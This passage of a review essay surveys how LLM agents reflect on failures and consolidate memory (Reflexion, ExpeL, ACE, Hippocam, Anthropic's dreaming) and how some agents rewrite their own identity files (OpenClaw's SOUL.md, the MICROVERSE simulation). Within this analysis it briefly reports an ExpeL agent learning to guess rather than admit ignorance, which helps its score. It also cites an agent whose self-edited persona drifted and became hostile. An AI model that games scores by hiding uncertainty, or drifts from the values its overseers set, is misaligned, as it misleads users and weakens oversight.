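Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, q the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after one round is then

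p(1 − b) + (1 − p)q

Stopping at correct answers sets b to zero, so the score can only rise or stay the same. Without that protection, a model that is usually right can lose more than it gains. GPT-4 scores 95.5% in mathematics, so spoiling one right answer in 20 would lower its score by 4.8 points, while repairing every error would raise it by only 4.5.

Even random guessing would raise the score under the protected condition. The common-sense questions have five options each. Suppose a program gets two more guesses at every question GPT-3.5 missed, picks at random from the options not yet tried, and is told after each guess whether it was right. On average, it would correct half of the errors and raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

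An example in the appendix of Reflexion shows how a verdict can reveal the correct answer. The question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, and the evaluator marks this wrong, which leaves only one possible answer. On the second attempt, the agent counts seven bands for each man but concludes that Craig has been in more, and passes. Its reflection attributes the first error to a difference between past and current bands, which neither count supports.

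The objection from Huang and colleagues applies more to some of Shinn's results than to others. The HumanEval agent had no access to the official tests, and running code provides information from outside the model. The ALFWorld agent received a signal when it completed a task, but so did the version without reflections.

Models have also become better at catching their own errors since 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in the reasoning of several open-weight models. The models often noticed and repaired the mistakes as they continued writing, with no outside feedback. This weakens the claim that language models cannot correct themselves at all. However, their task was easier than Reflexion's, because the mistake was in the reasoning just above in the same text, whereas a Reflexion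 agent has to explain why a whole series of actions failed.

Newer models don't necessarily gain from the full loop. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested a version of Reflexion with six models on requests that involve several household devices. Another model call acted as the evaluator, looking for confused reasoning and repeated errors. GPT-5-mini scored 86.2% when it answered in one go and 84.7% with Reflexion. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 79.0% to 76.6%, and a Grok 4 model rose from 86.3% to 87.8%. All three changes were within the margin of error of about six points. On 25 harder tasks about recovering from faults such as power cuts, the differences were also too small to distinguish from chance.

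That is weak evidence against Reflexion as Shinn and colleagues designed it, because this agent reflected during a single attempt and never started over. The published algorithm also multiplies each new verdict by the previous ones, so one failing verdict keeps the score at zero. The agent then writes a new reflection after every later step, even if nothing else goes wrong.

### Diagnoses that don't fit the log

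Some of the diagnoses in Shinn and colleagues' examples don't match the log. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries and fails to switch the lamp on there. In its reflection, the agent blames the order of its search: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." On the second attempt it again takes the mug first, but succeeds because it stays at desk 1. Although the reflection misdiagnosed the failure, it was probably still useful because it recorded where the lamp was.

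The wording came almost unchanged from the prompt. In the first version of the paper, the prompt includes two sample diagnoses meant to teach the self-reflection model to diagnose failures, but both are wrong. One gives the same advice about a bowl and a lamp, although the agent in that sample had found the lamp first and then failed to carry the bowl back to it. The other concerns an agent that had to heat a mug. It recommends picking up the mug, which the agent had already done, and heating it on a stove burner, but heating in ALFWorld requires a microwave, according to *ReflexGrad* (2025).

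*Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) gives another example involving a stove. A Reflexion agent failed to heat a tomato and wrote that it couldn't find a burner with a hot surface, although the room contained a microwave. The agent in *ReflexGrad* also began with the stove, but after four steps with little progress, it identified the microwave in its diagnosis and completed the task. A language model could therefore make the correct diagnosis, at least when the system prompted it soon after the mistake.

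In another of Shinn's examples, the agent succeeds by going against its reflection. It has to work out which role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. The agent looks up Gorden Kaye, the star of the comedy, who wasn't in the film, and gets the answer wrong. In its reflection, it recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. On the second attempt, it looks up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and answers correctly. Shinn and colleagues present the case as an agent learning from its mistakes.

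Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched systematically for this problem in old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 ALFWorld tasks that had required any reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. By their count, none of the 121 reflections in those tasks named the object the task was about. For a task about cooling a mug, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. When they reran the tasks with GPT-3.5 and an empty memory, two that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections took one attempt each.

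These figures may be unreliable. The paper says the agent solved none of the 16 tasks with its reflections, but it also lists how many attempts each one took, from 2 to 14, and those counts add up to exactly 121. Reflexion writes one reflection per failure and stops when it succeeds, so the agent with only two reflections presumably passed on its third attempt. Without memory, 14 of the 16 tasks were still unsolved after ten attempts, so the supposedly false reflections may have been helping. The rate would also be exactly zero if the numbering of the old logs didn't match the list the researchers used to look up the objects, and the comparison for the other two tasks would then fail too.

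Dixit and colleagues also had a program, instead of the model, pick out the failed actions from the log. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, named the right object every time without this help and solved two tasks. Identifying the object of the task is evidently a small part of a useful diagnosis.

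A reflection can also be too vague to act on. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that failed to use a sheet of paper in a workshop. It stored nine reflections, and in nearly all of them it wrote that it needed the correct name or method. Its log already contained evidence against the theory about names, because it had picked up a recipe using a shortened name. The recipe gave the missing action, mixing, but no reflection mentioned it, so the agent had nothing new to try.

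### Separating the diagnosis from the second try

*SRPO* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped reflections as *AEL* did, but used a model trained to reflect on mathematics problems. The model solved 73.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when given reflections on the right problem, 66.5% when given reflections of the same length from unrelated problems, and 65.8% when it simply retried. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the reflections' problem-specific content. The result may not apply to an agent like Shinn's, whose model had no training in reflection and whose failures were spread over many actions.

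Finding the cause of such a failure is hard because the first visible symptom may appear long after the mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes how a single bad step can lead to a series of others. An agent that never picked up the pan will fail to clean it, and could easily conclude that the sink is broken.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, measured how well models cope with this. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld and web shopping. Two AI models marked where each attempt went wrong and why, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the main failures. The researchers then asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 whether an attempt contained a failure, at which steps it occurred, and what had caused it. Both models answered the first question correctly for about 94% of attempts. They answered all three correctly for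 fewer than 30%, and the cause was what they most often got wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of these two and may do better. The reference answers are also somewhat uncertain, since the two AI annotators often disagreed about the type of failure before the expert reviewed their work.

The second half of the study tested whether understanding a failure helps an agent avoid it. An agent processed a series of recorded attempts, one of which contained a certain kind of mistake. The researchers then placed the agent in a new attempt, just before the point where a mistake of the same kind had occurred. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided repeating the mistake in 48.5% of cases if they had answered all three questions about the earlier attempt correctly, and in 37.3% of cases otherwise.

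Finding the right step without understanding the cause seems to be harmful. Agents avoided the mistake in 34.6% of the 745 cases in which the model had located it, including 363 in which it had also diagnosed the cause correctly. The published figures imply that in the other 382 cases, where the model had the right step but the wrong cause, agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation attached to the right step may mislead the agent. However, this is a correlation, and some mistakes may be harder both to explain and to avoid.

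Reflexion helped little in this test. With Qwen3-32B, it avoided the earlier mistake in 16.1% of the ALFWorld cases, compared with 15.4% for an agent with no memory of past attempts. With GPT-4.1, it did slightly worse than the agent without memory (16.5% against 18.5%). The low share of correct diagnoses could explain this, but the test was also harder than the one Shinn and colleagues used. Their agent retried the task it had just failed, whereas the agent in this test often had to apply a lesson to a different task after several unrelated attempts.

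## Merging lessons from many episodes

A Reflexion agent uses each diagnosis only on the task that led to it. For a lesson to help with other tasks, a later step has to compare it with lessons from other attempts and write a statement that the agent can read during any task. Researchers have proposed several rules for this merging, which differ in what they count and what they discard. These differences determine whether anyone can later check a statement against the events behind it.

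### Votes in ExpeL

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that practises on a set of training tasks and then gets a single try at each new one. During practice it retries failed tasks as a Reflexion agent does, so it often has both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. GPT-4 then goes through these attempts and revises a list of rules. At each step it reads the current list along with either one such pair or a set of successes at different tasks, and makes at most four changes to the rules.

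GPT-4 can add a rule, edit it, upvote it or downvote it. A new rule starts with a count of 2. An upvote or an edit raises the count by 1, and a downvote lowers it by 1. The software deletes the rule when the count reaches 0. Zhao and colleagues wanted this safeguard because even a successful attempt can contain poor moves, which may lead to poor rules.

The count records the model's judgments of a rule, not the amount of evidence for it. GPT-4 is instructed to upvote a rule that is "strongly relevant for the task" and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. A sound rule can therefore lose a point because a similar one is already on the list. GPT-4 is also instructed not to mention the attempts in the rules, so that they apply generally. As a result, each rule has a count but no links to the evidence behind it.

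With GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, giving the agent the rules and examples of its own successes at similar tasks raised its success rate from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. The rules alone raised it to 36% and 50%. When Zhao and colleagues also included the agent's written reflections in the merging step, success on HotpotQA fell to 29%, close to the original 28%. They suspect that some of the reflections were hallucinated, which is consistent with the faulty diagnoses in Reflexion's logs. A model that diagnoses a failure straight afterwards has no successful attempt at the same task to compare it with.

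One of the learned rules was to consider that the answer might be in what the agent had already observed. Afterwards, the agent tended to end a HotpotQA question with its most probable answer instead of replying "Unknown" as it had before. Zhao and colleagues present this as a new ability, but guessing can also only help the score, because a wrong answer and "Unknown" both count as failures. Such a rule could make an agent less willing to admit ignorance in settings where a wrong answer does more harm.

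### Context collapse and ACE's playbook

ExpeL changes its list one rule at a time. A simpler method, used by a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, is to have the model rewrite its entire memory after every task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that such a rewrite can discard most of the memory and reduce accuracy. They tested the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, such as email and payments, that an agent operates by writing code. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

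Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. A model that has to rewrite a long text tends to summarise it, and here a single rewrite removed more than 99% of what the agent had learned. The same kind of loss can also build up gradually over repeated updates.

Their alternative, ACE, stores the memory as a "playbook" of short entries and never has the model rewrite the whole thing. After an attempt, one model call extracts lessons from it and another turns them into new entries, which ordinary software adds to the playbook. The software also removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing the entries' embeddings. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful during later tasks.

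On AppWorld's standard tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when the model rewrote the whole playbook each time, and 70.3% with a playbook of separate entries. Most of ACE's benefit in this test therefore depended on not rewriting old entries.

ACE's counters come closer to testing a lesson than ExpeL's votes do, because they reflect what happened when the agent used it. But the agent itself judges whether the lesson helped, and the quality of the playbook depends on the feedback available. When labelling terms in financial reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a playbook. Updating the playbook after each item raised the score to 76.7% if the software supplied the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% if it didn't. Occasional bad lessons did less damage. When Zhang and colleagues inserted harmful lessons at every fifth step of training, the score was 76.1%, compared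 with 78.3% without them. The score fell below the starting level only when they inserted harmful lessons at every step.

### Counting how often a lesson recurs

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes a system that uses a count closer to evidence. After each attempt, the model writes one to three short lessons. AppWorld's own checks determine whether a lesson counts as evidence from a success or a failure. The software groups similar lessons, and the model merges two only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a support count, the number of lessons that went into it. The software checks that these counts add up to the original number of lessons, so no lesson can be lost unnoticed in merging.

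DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 attempts, and the system merged them into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson. The other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons, or about three per guideline.

An earlier version of the merging prompt specified a small set of highly relevant rules, and the model produced twelve. They read well but raised the share of completed tasks by only 2.9 percentage points, while all 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5. Much of the benefit seems to come from lessons the agent learned only once, which a model tends to drop when it summarizes.

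A lesson from a single event can be a good instruction, because following it usually does little harm even when it isn't needed. But the same event is very weak evidence about the agent's character or ability. If an agent keeps such a lesson, it should therefore store it as an instruction rather than a description of itself.

A guideline with a high support count can still be false. From several attempts, the model drew the lesson that it should keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. Jayaram and colleagues reworded the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. Completion of the hardest tasks then rose from 66.7%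 to 73.0%. The same model writes the lessons from all the separate attempts, so a misconception in the model can produce a high count.

### Coarser stories and lasting facts

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Hippocam, in which a model call condenses each finished piece of work into a first-person account. Once enough accounts have built up, another call merges the older ones into two separate texts, a narrative of what the agent did and a list of what it found out. Later passes merge these texts with newer material.

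The prompt tells the model to retell an existing narrative "one grain coarser" at each pass, first dropping the individual steps and then absorbing the separate outcomes into the larger undertaking. But the model must leave items of knowledge as they are, with every identifying detail, except to merge identical items or revise them in light of later findings. Each item is labelled good, bad or neutral, depending on whether it describes something that worked.

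Two further instructions limit what the agent can believe about itself. The model must write about the subject, not about the agent learning it, and must not infer anything the memory hasn't already established. It can therefore write "The lamp switches on with this command" but not "I am good with lamps". Also, only the first-person part of the memory fades.

The agent nevertheless receives all of this as its own past. Separate model calls wrote the text, but the prompt tells the agent that it did the work and wrote the memory itself, and that "nothing was relayed to you". In Smallville, by contrast, the model reads about Klaus as if he were someone else.

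Zeng and colleagues tracked how individual items of knowledge changed from one pass to the next, in a test where the agent chooses among 50 software tools. Items that the agent showed no sign of having used stayed unchanged 95.8% of the time, and only 0.1% disappeared. The model evidently followed the instruction to preserve knowledge. These figures don't support the paper's broader claim that unused knowledge gradually loses detail, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix. The narrative faded most clearly. The story of putting away a remote control at first included its destination, then shrank to one item in a list of completed tasks, and after that its details no longer appeared.

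The stored explanation of a failure could also change. In ALFWorld, the agent ran out of actions while looking for an apple and a potato. After it found such objects in later episodes, the stored explanation for the earlier failures became that searching took too many actions. This correction is possible only if the merging step includes both the later successes and the old failures.

Hippocam keeps the original messages beneath each merged text, and the agent can open them one layer at a time. Without the tool for opening them, the agent's accuracy on questions about facts that change over a long text fell from 41% to 27%. This result comes from a single run with 100 questions, but it suggests that evidence links help the agent as well as the people who audit it.

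### One log under four rules

Extending the earlier coding example shows how the rules differ. Suppose six of the agent's 31 tasks included a test with an empty input, and the agent retried each task it failed.

| Task | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Count the words in a text | Passed |
| 12 | Average of a list | Divided by zero on an empty list; passed after adding a check |
| 19 | Sort a list | Passed |
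| 27 | First line of a file | Crashed on an empty file, though the instructions had promised a header; passed after adding a check |
| 30 | Total of a list | Passed |
| 31 | Largest number in a list | Crashed on an empty list; passed after adding a check |

Each method now processes the finished log, so nothing it stores can affect these six results. The wording of the entries below is invented, but the numbers follow the published rules.

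| Method | What it might store | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | "Check for empty lists and files before processing them." | 4: added at 2 after task 12, edited after task 27, upvoted after task 31 |
| ACE | "Handle the empty list first." "Check that a file has a first line, even if the instructions promise one." | 0 helpful and 0 harmful for each, until the agent uses them |
| Support counts | The same two guidelines | 3 for the list guideline, from tasks 12, 30 and 31; 1 for the file guideline |
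| Use and Disuse | Narrative: "I wrote some small functions and fixed the ones that failed." Knowledge: "Dividing by the length of an empty list causes a crash (bad)." "The file in task 27 has no header (bad)." | None, but links to the original messages |

None of the numbers in the table is a count of the agent's three failures. ExpeL's 4 includes the 2 that every new rule receives. The support count of 3 matches only by coincidence, since it includes the success on task 30 and leaves out the failure on task 27. ACE's zeros mean that the agent hasn't tried the entries yet.

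### From "this failed three times" to "I am bad at this"

The entries in the table are either instructions, which resemble the commitments in a self-model, or facts about the code and its surroundings. None of them describes the agent, so merging doesn't by itself turn a series of failures into a belief about a fault in the agent.

When a prompt asks about the agent, for instance what its weaknesses are, the model may write, "I forget to handle empty inputs." This turns a record of what happened in three functions into a claim about what the agent usually does. If a later pass merges this claim with a similar note about negative numbers, the result may be "I am bad at edge cases", which also covers many situations the agent has never met.

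The most important information lost in merging is how many times the agent could have made the mistake. Three failures in 31 tasks is about 10%, but only six tasks tested an empty input, so the relevant rate is 50%. Even that rate is very uncertain. If the six tasks were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 12% to 88%, a range that the summary "I am bad at this" leaves out.

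The sentence also omits the causes of the failures and the agent's fixes. On task 27 the agent relied on an instruction that turned out to be wrong, which is different from forgetting and may not be a fault at all. It corrected all three functions on the second try, so it knows how to handle empty inputs but doesn't always do so at first. "Bad" also implies a comparison, and if other models fail four or five of the same six tasks, this agent is relatively good at them.

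A self-model could keep most of the detail from these episodes in one line: "Failed 3 of 6 tasks with empty inputs (12, 27, 31), one after wrong instructions; fixed all three on retry." This is longer than "I am bad at edge cases", but it includes counts that a later merging step could update with new results.

### How much memory a model can use

Keeping more detail helps only if the model can use it. Jayaram and colleagues tested this on 168 AppWorld tasks. Each model wrote and merged its own lessons, and the table shows the percentage of tasks it then completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets.

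| Model | No memory | All its guidelines | Best smaller set reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | – | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191) | 85.7 (47) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87) | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199) | 55.4 (about 29) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved each time the number of guidelines increased, from 12 to 19, 47 and 191. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with about 29 guidelines, some chosen for their high support and others for their similarity to the current task. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that too much does harm without causing any visible error.

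The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise. The gap between 55.4% and 51.2% is seven tasks, but they chose the best configuration using the same tasks on which they report results, which tends to exaggerate such gaps. GPT-5.5's gain is close to the noise threshold. Gemma-4-31B, also a fairly weak model, gained almost nothing from its full set and did worse with a very small one.

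The result with gpt-oss-120b has another possible explanation. Each model wrote its own lessons, so gpt-oss-120b, a weak model, had to rely on guidelines that may have been poor. A small selection may have helped by leaving out bad advice rather than by shortening the prompt. Giving gpt-oss-120b the guidelines that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote would help to separate the two explanations, but the study reports no such test.

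### When to merge, and where to keep the result

An agent that merges lessons after every task can use them on the next one, but it has only one new episode to consider each time it merges. Merging offline, between sessions, lets the model compare many episodes at once, but the agent repeats its mistakes in the meantime. The two approaches can be combined. In Zhang and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, an agent without a playbook averaged 42.4%, one that updated its playbook after each test task averaged 56.1%, and one that also started with a playbook built from training tasks averaged 59.5%.

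To limit cost, Hippocam waits until it has at least two new accounts and about 16,000 tokens of older material before merging. Even so, merging calls made up 34% of its total cost in the test with 50 tools.

All of these systems store their lessons as text. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents*, instead convert part of the agent's experience into learned numbers. They leave the model's own weights alone and train 20 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers placed in front of the text in the model's input. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher chooses an action after reading many past successes. The student reads only a few of them plus the 20 tokens, and training adjusts the tokens to reduce

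loss = −Σ log P(teacher's next token | learned tokens, task, history so far)

The loss is small when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's actions, so the tokens come to substitute for the successes the student didn't read.

Only successes go into the learned tokens. Lessons from failures remain as text in a queue, where new lessons eventually replace the oldest. The readable part of such an agent's memory therefore contains its recent mistakes, while some of its competence is stored as numbers that nobody can read. Someone who read only the text could misjudge the agent.

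The learned tokens added little accuracy. With Llama 3.1-8B, adding them changed the average score from 65.2% to 65.1% on database tasks and from 49.5% to 50.1% on operating-system tasks. Their main advantage was saving space. Qwen 2.5-7B ran out of memory when it had to read 32 past attempts as text, but not when the tokens replaced some of that text. Yu and colleagues tested only these two small models.

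*Experience Funnel* (2026) describes a system that alternates between storing lessons as text and training them into the model. It first improves a set of written skills, then trains the model on the useful behaviour, and afterwards keeps, revises or retires the text. In tests on simulated environments, web navigation and coding, this worked better than either text or training alone. The last step matters most for a self-model. If training has taught the coding agent to check for empty inputs, "I forget to handle empty inputs" is no longer true of it even without the note, so the note can safely be deleted.

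### Consolidation in commercial agents

In May 2026, Anthropic announced an offline merging feature called dreaming. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, agents write to their memory a little at a time as they work, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up. A dream reads the existing memory together with transcripts of past sessions and produces a new, reorganised memory. It merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. The old memory stays intact, so a developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreams can run on a schedule, and the developer can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically.

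Preferring the latest value makes sense for facts that change, such as a file's location, but less so for tendencies. If an agent fails three tests with empty inputs and then passes one, the pass doesn't contradict the failures, and the best summary is a rate. Jayaram and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention any count of the entries that went into a merged one. A fault seen once could therefore look the same after merging as a fault seen 20 times.

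Access to the transcripts lets a dream correct mistakes. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of independent notes on the feature, summarises experiments that Anthropic published in November 2026. In one, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had recorded a building as being on the wrong side of a mountain, so it kept falling off the same ledge. A dream compared the note with the transcript and corrected it, and Claude then reached the next city. It never got past the mountain when it kept the wrong note or had no memory. The notes also report Anthropic's warning about moving entries into the text that an agent loads in every session, because a wrong entry there affects every session.

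The evidence for commercial benefits is still limited. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests by the legal AI company Harvey, but it doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks. Two IBM products, the assistant CUGA and the platform watsonx Orchestrate, use the system with support counts. An early test on CUGA found no significant effect, but the team later discovered that a bug had prevented the agent from saving any new memories. After they fixed it, the full set of guidelines raised AppWorld completion from 87.8% to 93.2% with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged over two runs. With GPT-4.1, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

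According to the software company Arize, OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for background consolidation, but OpenAI's architecture differs from Anthropic's.

Dreaming can combine lessons from several agents, and Anthropic lists recurring mistakes among the patterns it finds. An agent may therefore read a note about a mistake it has never made. The note may still apply if the agents share a model and tools, but it could be false for an agent with a different model. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, so a developer can check where a note originated.

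## Identity profiles that agents rewrite themselves

The merging systems described so far mostly store lessons and facts. Some agents also have an identity profile, a text about their values, limits, personality and goals that the software loads whenever they act. The nearest equivalent in Smallville was the list of innate traits, which people wrote and the agents couldn't change. Newer software lets the model edit its own profile. Such an edit can affect more of what the agent does than a lesson about one kind of task, because the profile is in the prompt for every task.

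### The soul file in deployed agents

OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, runs an AI assistant on the user's machine and connects it to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It keeps the assistant's identity and memory in text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists these files, and the table combines that list with OpenClaw's instructions to the agent about writing to them.

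| File | Contents | When the model sees it | Who writes it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session | User and agent together at setup, then either of them at any time |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | Every session | The user, and the agent when it learns a lesson |
| USER.md | The user's preferences | Every session | The agent, including in a review every few days |
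| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the user | The agent in those sessions, and a nightly merging routine |
| Daily notes | A log for each day | Recent days at the start of a session, others on request | The agent as it works |

The soul file starts from a template, which the user and the agent adapt before the agent has done anything. OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, a script for the first session, opens with "You just woke up. Time to figure out who you are." The agent and the user choose a name, a manner and an emoji. Then they write in SOUL.md what matters to the user and how the agent should behave. This first self-model is therefore based on a conversation about preferences, not on episodic records.

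After that, the agent may revise the file at its own discretion. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." It also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change.

Users can also ask for a rewrite. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* supplies a prompt that tells the agent to give itself strong opinions, delete any rule that sounds corporate, and allow itself to swear. The agent writes the new file to match the personality the user requested. The guide also advises against turning the file into a life story or a changelog. A file that follows this advice is short and readable, but it doesn't link its claims to evidence, so a reader can't tell whether a line such as "I have strong opinions" came from the agent's experience, the template or the user.

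OpenClaw's routine reflection updates the agent's records of preferences and facts, but not its soul file. The *AGENTS.md template* has the agent review its daily notes every few days and move lasting preferences to USER.md and lasting facts to MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a nightly routine that adds long-term entries only to MEMORY.md. The routine leaves out material from untrusted sources, attaches a source reference to each new entry, and by default rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the old entries. It also strips recalled memories out of the transcripts it reads, so that the agent doesn't relearn its own notes as new events. These checks protect MEMORY.md, while the soul file is protected mainly by the request to tell the user about changes and by any old versions the user has backed up.

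The soul file also doesn't cover everything the agent does. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the helpers that an agent starts for larger tasks receive its operating rules but not its soul file, and a developer can set the software to swap in a different persona when a session begins.

Other developers have different rules for who can edit the profile. In Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes*, a guide to a similar assistant, the user edits the soul file in a text editor. Hermes reads the file when a session starts, scans it for planted instructions and puts it first in the prompt. It also saves facts to a separate memory by itself. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, stores the persona in a block of text that stays in the prompt. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* explains that an agent can rewrite its blocks by default, but a developer can make a block read-only.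 In the forum thread *How does memory work in Letta?*, one deployed agent reported that a person had set its read-only identity block, while it maintained more than a dozen other blocks on subjects such as common user problems.

Because the profile is a file, a user can also lose it. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, which covers running OpenClaw inside an isolated environment, warns that a user who deletes the environment permanently loses the agent's persona and memory unless they have a backup.

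Researchers who want stable agents may stop them from editing their own profiles. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. They did not let the agents edit their profile file, SOUL.md, citing an earlier report of an agent whose personality had drifted and become hostile after such edits. Because people wrote the profiles, the results can't show what the agents would have written about themselves.

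### Twenty-five agents in a desert

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulation built to record how agents rewrite their profiles. The simulation places 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert of 50 by 50 cells. Each agent sees two cells in every direction. At every time step, or tick, it loses some water and takes one of eight actions, such as moving, talking, trading or attacking. A device at the centre supplies about 37 units of water per tick for everyone, and an agent that runs out dies permanently.

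The researchers wrote a profile for each agent, listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters range from the deeply helpful, such as a teacher searching for her lost pupils, to the ruthless, such as a poisoner and a cult leader. The software keeps an original copy of the profile, which never changes, and a current copy, which the model may rewrite. The prompt includes both at every tick, so the agent always has access to its starting point, which might be lost if each edit replaced the only copy.

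As in Smallville, reflection starts when the importance ratings of new memories add up to a threshold, but here the agent decides what to record and rates it as it acts. The suggested ratings are 1 for an empty cell, 9 for seeing a death or coming close to crossing a core boundary, and 10 for upholding or betraying a central value. When the threshold is reached, the model receives both profiles and some of its highest-rated memories, draws conclusions and decides whether to revise the current profile. The prompt allows a revision only if the experiences "have genuinely changed you", and includes a note that most reflections change nothing.

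A program measures change by comparing the original list of moral boundaries with a later one. It treats two lines as versions of the same boundary only if they pass two similarity tests. One is Jaccard similarity, the number of words the lines share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lines combined. "I will not betray someone who trusted me" and "I will not lie to someone who trusted me" share seven of ten distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.70. The cut-off is 0.8, so the program counts them as two boundaries. That seems right here, but the program would also count a faithful paraphrase in new words as one boundary removed and another added.

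### Promises not to deceive oneself

The pilot study had nine runs of up to 300 ticks. Each agent lost 1, 2 or 3 units of water per tick, with three runs at each rate, and the reflection threshold was 60. Ng and colleagues found that agents added 111 moral boundaries in these runs. The most common theme was self-deception, with 27 additions (24%). Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, the cult leader, wrote, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

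The longest example concerns Hale, a water trader whose original profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". In six of the nine runs, he died before reflecting. In another, he revised his profile five times, although he never completed a trade. He wrote that he had failed his boundaries "through reorganization, not through clear choice". Later he used the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. By the end, his personality description included "capable of self-deception".

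Hale's surroundings could explain the missing trades just as well as Hale's character, so the revisions may not show growing self-knowledge, even though they read that way. A trade goes through only if the two agents stand on adjacent cells and submit exactly matching terms in the same tick. They have to agree on those terms first, and each message takes a tick to arrive. An agent also sees at most 25 of the 2,500 cells at once. A trader searching sincerely could easily fail under these rules, and a statement about the situation ("partners are hard to reach") would then be more accurate than one about character. The simulation keeps a full log of actions, but Ng and colleagues haven't yet checked the revisions against it.

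### Where the moral language may come from

The agents didn't copy the term "self-deception" from the prompts, which never use it. But the design encourages this kind of writing in several ways. Ng and colleagues note that showing an agent its original and current selves side by side may imply that it should have changed. The line about most reflections changing nothing discourages change, and only a run that hides the original profile during reflection could show which influence is stronger. Ng and colleagues plan such a run but haven't done it.

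The importance ratings may have a similar effect. Since deaths and moral tests get the highest scores, the memories the model reviews during reflection are likely to be about its boundaries. An agent that spent most of its time walking across empty sand would still reflect mainly on its few moral crises.

Some of the themes were also in the profiles from the start. One of Seraveth's original values is "Trust no one fully, least of all myself", so her promise not to rationalise builds on self-distrust that the researchers had written. Drusa's only original boundary was about what she would and wouldn't lie about. The new lines may be good character writing based closely on the profiles, with little influence from what happened in the desert.

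Another possible source is post-training, the stage at which developers train a model to be helpful and harmless. When an agent with a ruthless persona develops moral limits, it may just be returning to the model's usual behaviour. Ng and colleagues expected ruthless agents to add boundaries that protect others more often than helpful agents add antisocial ones. Testing this explanation requires a group of agents with no assigned persona, to show what the model writes about itself by default, and the study has none.

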